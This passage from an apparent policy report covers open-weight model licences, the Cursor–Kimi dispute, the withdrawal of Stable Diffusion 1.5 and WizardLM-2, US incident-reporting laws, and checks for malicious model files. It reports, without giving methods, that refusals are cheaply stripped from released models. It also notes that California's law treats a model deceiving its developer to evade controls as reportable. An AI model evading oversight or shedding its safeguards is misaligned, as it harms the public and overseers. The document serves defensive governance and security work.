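| Fine-tuning and other changes | Allowed, though the licence doesn't mention fine-tuning | Allowed, and whoever makes a derivative owns it | Allowed, with fine-tuning named |
| Redistribution | Allowed, including sale | Allowed, with a "Built with Llama" label | Allowed, including sale |
| Naming | No rule | The name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K3" |
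| Training other models on the outputs | Not mentioned | Allowed, but the naming rule applies | Not mentioned |
| Prohibited uses | None listed | A separate acceptable use policy | Only illegal use |
| Termination | No clause | Meta may end the licence after a breach, and the recipient must delete the model | No clause |
| What the next recipient must get | The copyright and permission notice | A copy of the agreement and an attribution notice | The copyright and permission notice |
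| Large companies | No rule | Those with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement |

The MIT licence doesn't mention fine-tuning, which is typical of software licences. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such licences don't work as intended for models because they don't define what people do with models. The GPL, for example, is supposed to make anyone who distributes altered software share the source code. But according to the paper, a recipient can keep its version of a GPL model closed without breaking any term.

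Llama's naming rule applies even to some models that contain none of Llama's weights. If a company trains a new model from scratch, uses Llama 4 to write 1% of the training examples and distributes the model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's Llama 2 licence was stricter and banned using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares that version's terms with the previous version's. More recently, Meta has used a permissive licence for at least one model. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

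The terms can also depend on where the recipient is based. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. A hospital in Lyon therefore has no licence to download and fine-tune these models, although it may use a product that someone else has built on them.

What a recipient may make from a model also depends on how it gets the model. The Kimi K3 licence doesn't restrict distillation, so a company that downloads the weights may apparently train a competing model on the outputs. But Databricks, which offers Moonshot's Kimi models as a hosted service, forbids its customers from doing this. A distribution record should therefore state both which model is being shared and how the recipient will get it.

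Only the Llama licence requires deletion, and Meta has no technical means to enforce this. Termination may not affect later recipients, because anyone who uses Llama 4 accepts the agreement with Meta directly. If a hospital passes a fine-tuned copy to a clinic and Meta then ends the hospital's licence, the clinic's own agreement seems to continue.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In 2026 Cursor, which makes a tool that writes and edits code, launched the model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had released K2.5 in January under a "Modified MIT License", according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*.

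Users found a reference to Kimi, Moonshot's model, in the technical name of Cursor's Composer 2. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, one of them quoted the condition that Moonshot had added to the MIT licence and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it. The condition required a company to display Kimi's name prominently if it used the model, or a derivative, in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

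eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor then confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot's Kimi account supported Cursor. It said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

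The display condition covers derivatives, so it still applies after Cursor's own training. Cursor's revenue was probably also above the licence's threshold. The blog WhyOps estimated it at around $167 million a month, more than eight times that threshold. If the public licence was the only one that applied, Cursor appears to have broken it.

However, Moonshot could have waived the display condition in a private contract with Fireworks or Cursor, or the companies could have overlooked it and settled the matter afterwards. They haven't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Moonshot's statement that the partnership was authorised makes a claim against Cursor unlikely, but it doesn't show that Cursor met every term.

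Moonshot's own staff seem to have been confused. WhyOps reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence, and that two other employees posted about the problem and later deleted their posts. Within 24 hours, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor on the launch. WhyOps infers that the head of pretraining didn't know about the partnership. A distribution record would have let him check who had approved Cursor's use, and on what terms, before he posted.

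The Kimi K3 licence is clearer about this situation. Its display and hosting conditions don't apply to anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's "certified inference partners". If Fireworks were such a partner, a customer in Cursor's position could cite a published exemption, though it isn't clear that "use" covers heavy retraining as well as sending prompts.

Moonshot also tightened its terms for hosting companies. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the earlier licence had no special rule for them and that seven providers were already offering K3 when he wrote. The $20 million limit applies to the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, so a firm that earns $500 million from data storage would need an agreement with Moonshot before offering even a small paid K3 service.

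### Enforcing a licence against an unwilling recipient

The Composer 2 dispute was easy to resolve because Cursor is a known company with a commercial link to the developer. Disputes over military use are harder to resolve. *Beyond the Binary* cites an allegation that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it, and treats this as evidence that licences are often hard to enforce.

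To enforce Llama 4's terms in a case like this, Meta would first have to learn about the use, which might take place on a closed network. It would then need to show that the model came from Llama, perhaps with a fingerprint, and identify who had accepted the licence. The agreement gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction. Even if Meta won there, a foreign military could ignore an order to delete the model.

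Despite the allegation, use restrictions can still influence some recipients. A bank or a university has good reason to obey the restrictions because it has lawyers, as well as assets and a reputation to protect. Courts have also treated the conditions of open-source software licences as enforceable, although it is less certain that copyright protects weights, since a training program rather than a person sets their values. A developer should therefore expect a licence to influence recipients who would worry about a lawsuit, but should not count it in the threat model as a protection against anyone else.

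### How licence terms disappear

Licence terms can also disappear without anyone intending to break them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what they call licence drift, the loss of obligations as material passes from datasets to models and then to applications. They collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only projects whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning one in a comment, which left 136,375 software projects.

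In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Of these conflicts, 84.9% involved a model with an AI-specific licence in a project with a permissive one. AI-specific licences often restrict how people may use a model, but only 0.4% of the projects that used models with these licences kept a licence of that kind. Projects kept noncommercial licences in 6.7% of cases.

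The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on one rule. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict when a project uses a model with an AI-specific licence and doesn't include the model's terms. An EU compatibility table, which doesn't cover these licences properly, found conflicts in only 3.2% of the same links. Without the largest category of conflicts, the study's rate would fall to about 5%. Some projects in that category may not have broken a licence, because their code downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs and they don't distribute the weights themselves. The result is therefore better evidence that users don't see the terms than that a third of projects are unlawful. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that most are mistakes.

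Permissive terms get lost as well. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by the same research group of 4,077 models and 16,408 applications that carry a permissive label. Only 4.2% of the models came with the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Most model publishers had only chosen "MIT" or "Apache-2.0" as a label on the page.

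This makes it hard for even a careful recipient to comply, because they have to pass on a notice that the publisher never supplied. Without the text, it is legally unclear what permission the publisher has given. Even when models had complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications using them kept the model's notice.

Licence conflicts can also build up inside a single model. Duan and colleagues give the example of MixLoRA, which its makers published under Apache 2.0. They had fine-tuned it from Llama 2, which is under Meta's licence, on a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use. A company that read only the Apache label could easily sell a product that broke the other two licences. A developer can reduce this problem by putting the full licence in the same folder as the weights and naming the parent model and datasets, but it can't make recipients keep that information there when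 they pass the model on.

### Altered models in circulation

Some derivatives differ from the original mainly in what they no longer refuse. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. That count covers only one type of alteration. CBS News later found more than 8,000.

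*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, says the maker of one tool for altering models claimed that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Downloads don't show how many people use the models, since one person may download several and one copy can serve many users. The tool's maker also said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer shouldn't count on having days to watch for problems before an unrestricted version appears.

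These models have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. NPR also reported more worrying uses. In one case, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The evidence is mostly anecdotal because the models run on people's own computers.

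Neither the MIT licence nor the Kimi K3 licence forbids recipients from removing a model's refusals. A developer that wants to object to such a version has to prohibit it in the licence, and even then may only be able to ask hosting sites to take it down. Google told the Financial Times that altered versions are a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own models before release.

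### Why a test of the original doesn't cover its derivatives

Google's tests covered Gemma as released. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a safety evaluation applies only to the weights tested, and that nothing ensures anyone will test models made from them. It cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Each generation of derivatives can differ more from what the developer tested.

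Recipients can make a model less safe by accident. A hospital might weaken a model's refusals when it fine-tunes the model, or merge two models that are each safe but that together have knowledge neither had alone. Connecting an unchanged model to the hospital's email system can also create a danger, because a wrong answer may be sent to a patient. An adapter does nothing by itself, so it needs to be tested together with the model it modifies.

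A worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss can cover many milder changes in advance, but only for the dangers it examines. The hospital learns very little from it about whether its own version of the model misreads scan reports.

As with marginal risk, small increases in harmful answers can add up over generations, so re-tests should compare each derivative with the original model rather than with its parent. If the original gives harmful answers to 10 of 1,000 prompts and the limit is five more, no derivative in any generation may give more than 15.

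### When the modifier has a provider's duties

Licences usually leave the recipient responsible for what it makes. Under the Llama 4 agreement, the recipient owns its derivatives, accepts the risks of using them and must cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over how it used or distributed the model. These terms divide responsibility between Meta and the recipient, but they don't determine whom a regulator should expect to document or test the new model.

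Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 give a rough test for when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. It does so if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed one. The new provider's documentation duties cover only what it changed, such as the new training data. If the modified model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

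Cursor would probably be a provider under this test if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. Robinson's figures imply that Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot used for the base model, or nine times the threshold, assuming he and the Commission count computing power the same way.

A hospital that fine-tunes a large model on its own reports would use far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, so it wouldn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model. It could still have other duties under the AI Act, for example if it turned the result into a medical product.

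The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little, so someone who does only that falls far below the threshold. A developer that shares weights with a named customer can fill this gap with a contract that requires tests after any change, however small.

### A sample clause on derivatives

The clause below is an illustration for the hospital that receives weights to summarise scan reports on its own servers. The numbers are invented, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording. The hospital's recipients must sign directly with the developer so that the developer can act against them without relying on the hospital.

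> **Derivatives.** (1) The Hospital may quantise the Model, fine-tune it and train adapters for it, but only to summarise radiology reports. The Hospital may not merge the Model with another model, deliberately weaken its refusals, or train any other model on its outputs. Any other change requires the Developer's written consent. (2) Any model that the Hospital makes from the Model or from an earlier Derivative is a Derivative, and this agreement applies to it. (3) Before it uses a Derivative with patients' data, and again after each further change to the weights, filters or tools, the Hospital must run the safety and accuracy tests in Schedule A with the same filters and connected tools that it will use in practice. The Hospital may not use a Derivative that gives harmful answers to more than 15 of the 1,000 safety prompts, or whose accuracy score is more than two percentage points below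 that of the Model as the Developer supplied it. (4) For each Derivative, the Hospital must record its hash, its parent model, the data used to change it, the test results and the name of the person who approved it, and must send these records to the Developer within 14 days of a request. (5) The Hospital may not publish the Model or a Derivative, or give a copy to anyone else, including an affiliate, contractor or cloud host, unless the Developer has approved that recipient in writing and the recipient has signed an agreement with the Developer that contains this clause. (6) When this agreement ends, the Hospital must stop using the Model and all Derivatives, delete every copy, including backups, and send the Developer a signed list of what it deleted.

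## Withdrawing published weights: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2

The hospital in the sample clause must delete its copies when the agreement ends, but people who download a public model usually make no such promise. A developer that wants to withdraw a public model therefore depends on hosting sites and on users' goodwill. The company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face almost two years after publishing it, and Microsoft deleted its language model WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it. Other people kept copies of both models online.

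### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a dispute over who could release it

Several organisations contributed to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures from written descriptions. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child safety nonprofit Thorn, traces the model's origins. Runway published the model in October 2022, building on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. The start-up Stability AI supplied computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset of several billion links to pictures on the web, curated by the nonprofit LAION.

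Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had published, calling the model a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced the request in *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page. Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and didn't know what agreements, if any, Stability AI and Runway had. It left the model online, flagged the rights as disputed, and asked both companies to explain their positions in the thread.

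Runway's chief executive replied that version 1.5 continued research by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the Munich university. He denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request without explanation, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

The argument over credit continued. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes Björn Ommer, the professor who led the Munich research, as saying Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it". Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the company had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator alongside Runway and Ommer's group.

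The right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5 depended on what its contributors had agreed, not on who did the research or supplied the computing power. They don't seem to have made any agreement public. Hugging Face could confirm that the upload came from Runway's account, but it had no way to tell whether Runway had promised Stability AI a say in the release.

One user in the thread argued that nobody could take the model back, because the licence on earlier versions gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute the model and its derivatives, and version 1.5 was an earlier version with more training. The licence may well protect people who already have a copy, but it doesn't show whether Runway broke a promise to its partner. In a separate thread, *Report : Legal issue(s)*, another user, alexjc, questioned whether Runway could license the model, because its page described the training dataset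 as meant for research.

Co-developers can avoid most of this by naming the release authority in the distribution record before training starts. If every partner must agree, any one of them can block a release forever. If one partner decides alone, the others may be held responsible for a model they wanted to hold back. A compromise is to give each partner 14 days to object and to name an outside person who settles objections. The record should also state who can withdraw the model later, since they may disagree about that too.

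### Abuse images in the training data, and removal in 2024

In June 2023 Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make sexual images of children. Six months later, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset. Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse* gives the number of suspected images as 3,226. LAION took the dataset down. Thiel's report recommended ending distribution of models based on version 1.5 "where feasible", unless someone had added safety measures.

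The report was cautious about how much the abuse images had affected the model. They probably had some influence. But a passage from the report, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, explains that a model can also combine what it learns from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. A developer that only deleted the abuse images and retrained the model might therefore end up with a replacement that could do the same harm.

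Runway left the model up for another eight months before removing it on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). It called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models". Thorn adds that the researcher David Evan Harris had contacted some of the organisations involved before the removal. Runway's explanation did not give people who already had the model a safety reason to delete it.

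Old links now led to an error page. When aki0327 asked for help on Hugging Face's forum in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, another user pointed to a different repository with the same content. A community account had uploaded that copy, which showed 2.36 million downloads on Hugging Face in November 2025. A second copy, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes as a mirror of Runway's deprecated model, was still online in August 2026.

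Thorn found no similar removal on GitHub or on Civitai, another site for sharing image models. Removing the original also did not remove its derivatives. The most popular tools in the offender communities Thorn studied were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on adult sexual images. Hobbyists and informal groups make most of these versions, so asking Runway to act would not have reached them.

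### WizardLM-2: a required test that researchers missed

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, whose largest version they had fine-tuned from Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. In a post of 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for harmful output. The researchers said they hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new release process.

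Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information that Slashdot quotes. Nobody disputed the board's authority over this release, but Microsoft's researchers could publish without its approval. The board could prevent an accident like this by controlling the password to the company's public accounts, so that only the board's staff could upload a model. A researcher could still leak the file deliberately from a personal account.

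404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft deleted it, then re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a hosting company, had also put the model online and still invited readers to try it when writing about the withdrawal. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which a search for "WizardLM" would miss.

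OctoAI, an outside company, posted about toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 while Microsoft was still completing the toxicity test it had missed. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, and it isn't clear what its own test found. A developer that misses a safety test doesn't know whether its model is safe. WizardLM-2 may have been no worse than other open models of the time.

Some invented numbers show how little time a developer has. Suppose 500 people an hour download a new model, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of posting it elsewhere. The earlier formula for leaks among recipients then gives the chance that at least one of them has reposted it, or will:

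| Time before withdrawal | Downloads | Chance of at least one repost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 250 | 22% |
| 1 hour | 500 | 39% |
| 4 hours | 2,000 | 86% |
| 1 day | 12,000 | Over 99.9% |

The mistake is much easier to catch before the first download. A developer could upload the files privately, have a second person compare them with the distribution record the next day, and only then make them public.

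### An incident plan for weights in other people's hands

Suppose the engineer's start-up posts the hospital's model online. The developer can't reach the downloaded copies, but it can still do several useful things:

| Step | What the developer does | Effect on an uncontrolled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searches hosting sites and answers reports from outsiders | None by itself, and it misses private copies |
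| Confirm the version | Compares hashes, then fingerprints if someone has changed the file | None, but it avoids action against the wrong model |
| Notify known recipients | Contacts everyone on the distribution list | None on strangers' copies, though recipients can secure or delete their own |
| Ask hosts to remove it | Sends each site the hashes and the grounds for removal | The copy is harder to find, but downloads still work |
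| Publish an advisory | Explains the problem and what users should do | Careful users may delete it |
| Supply a replacement | Releases a corrected model | Willing users may switch, but attackers keep the old one |
| Support defenders | Gives likely targets information and tools | The copy does less damage, even if nobody finds it |
| Report to authorities | Files legal reports and gives evidence to the police | Investigators may seize particular copies or stop particular users |

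Detection fails if nobody reads the reports, so the plan should name a person to answer them, and a deputy. The search should cover exact matches, quantised copies, and renamed copies like the one OctoAI hosted.

The developer should warn known users before removing the official copy, unless every extra hour of downloads is dangerous. Programs that load the model from its old address will stop working when the page disappears, and their owners will look for a substitute, as aki0327 did. A stranger's mirror may contain altered weights, so the warning should include a safe alternative or at least the hashes of the genuine files.

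Hosts can act quickly when a request identifies specific files. Stability AI complained about leaked files from SDXL, a later image model. In another *Report : Legal issue(s)* thread, multimodalart then told a repository's owner that Hugging Face would make the repository private until the files were gone. The owner deleted them, which removed one copy. Takedowns achieve less against a model that has already spread widely, as LLaMA had. If the release was authorised under an irrevocable licence, the developer may have no legal right to demand removal and will need to persuade the host on safety grounds.

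An advisory should list the affected versions, give users instructions, and describe the harm without showing attackers how to cause it. Runway's "planned deprecation" didn't do this. Announcing a withdrawal can attract people who want the withdrawn model, so the developer should have its removal requests to hosts ready before it publishes the advisory.

LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024, eight months after it withdrew the original, but this had no effect on models already trained on the old one. Thorn wants hosting sites to remove such models and restore them only after developers have rebuilt them without the abuse images. That would help people who use the official version, but an offender has no reason to switch to the rebuilt model.

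Supporting defenders is the most useful step against a copy that nobody can find, because it reduces the harm the copy can do. For a model that is good at hacking, this means helping companies fix software flaws before attackers find them, as in a staged release. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers in the LAION case sent the web addresses of the abuse images to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada. The organisations could work to get the images taken off the web, even though neither they nor the researchers could change the models.

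No withdrawal or advisory from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested all eight steps on one set of weights. The developer could rehearse the steps with a simulated leak and measure how long it takes to reach each recipient and host.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* expected enforcement to begin in 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives four kinds of incident:

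- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds;
- loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

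Theft of the weights is therefore not reportable under the first item unless someone gets hurt. If a thief used them for a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage but no injuries, the second item might apply instead. The first item also requires that the access was unauthorised, which is hard to determine when co-developers disagree about who could release the model. A written record of who had that authority would help here too.

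A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be a law enforcement or public safety agency (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report to the Office gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation first.

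New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, written before the legislature amended the act. IRMI lists the same four items for New York and California reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amended act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as California does. New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's cap is $1 million per violation.

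A developer should check New York's amended definition of an incident separately, because if it is broader than California's, a theft could be reportable before anyone is hurt.

Suppose a thief takes a frontier model's weights on 1 March 2027 and uses them in an attack that injures someone on 1 May. The developer learns of the theft immediately and connects it to the injury on 3 May. Under California's weights clause, the developer's 15 days to report probably start on 3 May and end on 18 May. New York's 72-hour reporting period would end on 6 May if the attack meets the state's definition of an incident and the developer decides on 3 May that one has occurred. Under either law, the stolen copy would have been circulating for more than two months before the reporting deadline.

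Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2 predate these laws, and were probably far too small to meet California's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26 training operations. The statute encourages voluntary reports about smaller models. A developer can also set its own lower trigger, such as any suspected copy outside the approved list. The developer will often rely on the recipient to report a problem, so the contract could require the hospital to call within 24 hours of suspecting a theft.

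## Checking a model file at load time

A recipient can catch some incidents early by checking a model file before opening it. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that could run when someone opened them. The site's scanner had not flagged either model. Hugging Face removed both in less than 24 hours and changed the scanner. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes Karlo Zanki, an engineer at ReversingLabs, who thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an active attack.

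### File formats that can run code

Both models used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and the loader follows them in order. Some of these instructions call functions on the user's computer. A legitimate model may need these calls to reassemble its parts, but an attacker can use them to run other commands. Those commands may run before the loader reports an error, so a model that fails to open can still do damage.

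Hugging Face created a simpler format, safetensors, that cannot hold such instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the blocks of numbers in the model. The rest of the file is the numbers. Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of them. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these files.

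If the hospital receives its radiology model as a pickle file, it can open the file with the restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used software library for building and running models. This loader accepts only numbers and a short list of approved functions. Restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which a restricted loader called PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252 such models.

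A restricted loader can have flaws of its own. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes one in PyTorch's loader that let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.10.0.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools with supposedly secure ways to load a complete model. In four of the six, the tool stored the model as structured text but turned parts of that text back into working code. The developers have since fixed the flaws.

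A weights file that contains only numbers still needs a program to define the model's layers and do the calculations. If the hospital downloads that program from a stranger, the program could run malicious code even if the weights are in a safe format.

### What malware scanners miss

A malware scanner looks for suspicious instructions in a file without carrying them out. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones:

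| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless models it flagged | Malicious models it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could scan. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, therefore gets a perfect score for malicious models even though it couldn't scan seven of them. If a hospital's scanner can't read a file, the hospital should treat that file as unchecked, not clean.

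The older scanners mainly check the names of the functions that a file calls. DITTO also checks what the file does with them, and uses a language model to judge whether that looks like normal loading. The result depends on which language model it uses. DITTO missed 24 malicious models when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the usual one. Qin and colleagues also assembled the test themselves, so their scanner may do worse on files that other people choose.

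False alarms matter because most models are harmless. Suppose one model in 1,000 is malicious and a scanner always catches it. If the scanner also flags 28.7% of harmless models, the hospital gets about 287 false alarms for each real one. At 0.7%, it gets about seven. Staff who investigate hundreds of false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious.

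A "Safe" label can also be wrong. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded malicious files to the site that exploited the flaws they had found. The site labeled two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners.

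These scanners search for harmful code, not for harmful behaviour that the model learned in training. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that people can't tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights and find out only when they run it. If someone had trained the radiology model to overlook a certain kind of tumour, its file would pass a malware scan.

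### Hashes, signatures and the signer's identity

After the scan, the hospital computes each file's hash and compares it with the developer's list. If the hashes match, the hospital has the same bytes that the developer listed. The list has a separate hash for each file, so if a file was damaged in the download, the hospital can identify it and download only that file again.

A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the list it is checked against. An intruder who replaces the files on a download page can also replace the hashes beside them. To prevent this, the developer adds a digital signature to the list using a private key that it keeps secret, and the hospital verifies the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can't sign a new list in the developer's name without the private key.

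The hospital also has to check who signed the list, because anyone can create a key and use it to sign a malicious model. Maruseac pointed out that several Hugging Face accounts offer models called Llama, but only one belongs to Meta. Security researchers uploaded malicious models from some of the other accounts to show that a familiar name is not enough to trust a model.

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification combines these checks. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) gives a command for verifying a model in which the user names the expected signer and the service that confirms the signer's identity. Companies that already have their own signing certificates can use those instead.

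Adoption is still limited. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. In July 2026 Maruseac said that OpenSSF was working with Kaggle, another site for sharing models, to sign models on upload. He described a future in which libraries such as PyTorch would check a model's signature before loading it and stop if the signature was invalid. Google (2025) had described a similar aim over a year earlier. For now, the hospital usually has to run the check itself.

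The hospital also has to decide when to verify the model. Maruseac suggested that a user could verify a model once and then keep it in storage that nobody can alter. Otherwise, the hospital should repeat the check each time it loads the model, because someone inside the organisation could change the file after the first check. He mentioned interns who had sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with saved copies of a model.

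If the signature is valid, the hospital knows that the named signer signed exactly these bytes. The signature alone doesn't show that the signer tested the model, or that the hospital is allowed to have it or to use it to read scans.

The last check is the hospital's local policy. For example, its loader could accept only safetensors files that have passed a scan and carry a signature from one of three named developers. If the radiology model meets these rules, the hospital is willing to run it. But the hospital's staff wrote the rules, so meeting them doesn't show that the developer agreed to the hospital running it.

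### Why the file can't show who may use it

Suppose again that an engineer takes the hospital's exact files to a start-up. A load check that uses only the files and their signatures will give the same result at the start-up as at the hospital.

The right answer, *A*(*x*, *r*, *u*, *t*), depends on the recipient *r*, the use *u* and the date *t* as well as the files *x*. It is "yes" for the hospital and "no" for the start-up, so a check that returns the same result for both must be wrong about one of them. A longer hash or a better scanner would not help, because the files do not contain the recipient, use or date, which the release authority has to supply.

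Four cases show how the two answers can differ:

| Case | What the load check finds | Whether the holder may use the model | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up has a stolen exact copy | Every hash matches and the signature is valid | No, because nobody approved the start-up | Check the list of approved recipients and demand that the start-up stop using the copy |
| The hospital makes a quantised copy that its contract permits | The hash is not on the developer's list | Yes, once the hospital has run the required tests | Record and sign the new hash |
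| The hospital's file is damaged in transit | The hash is not on the developer's list | Yes, but it needs an intact copy | Download the damaged file again |
| An offline site has a revoked model and updates its revocation list every 90 days | Everything passes until the new list arrives | No, from the date of the revocation | Tell the site directly and deliver the new list early |

The quantised copy and the damaged file fail the hash check in the same way, and so would a maliciously altered file. The hospital should keep the quantised copy but replace the damaged file. It therefore has to find out why a hash changed before it signs the new one, or it could approve an attacker's version.

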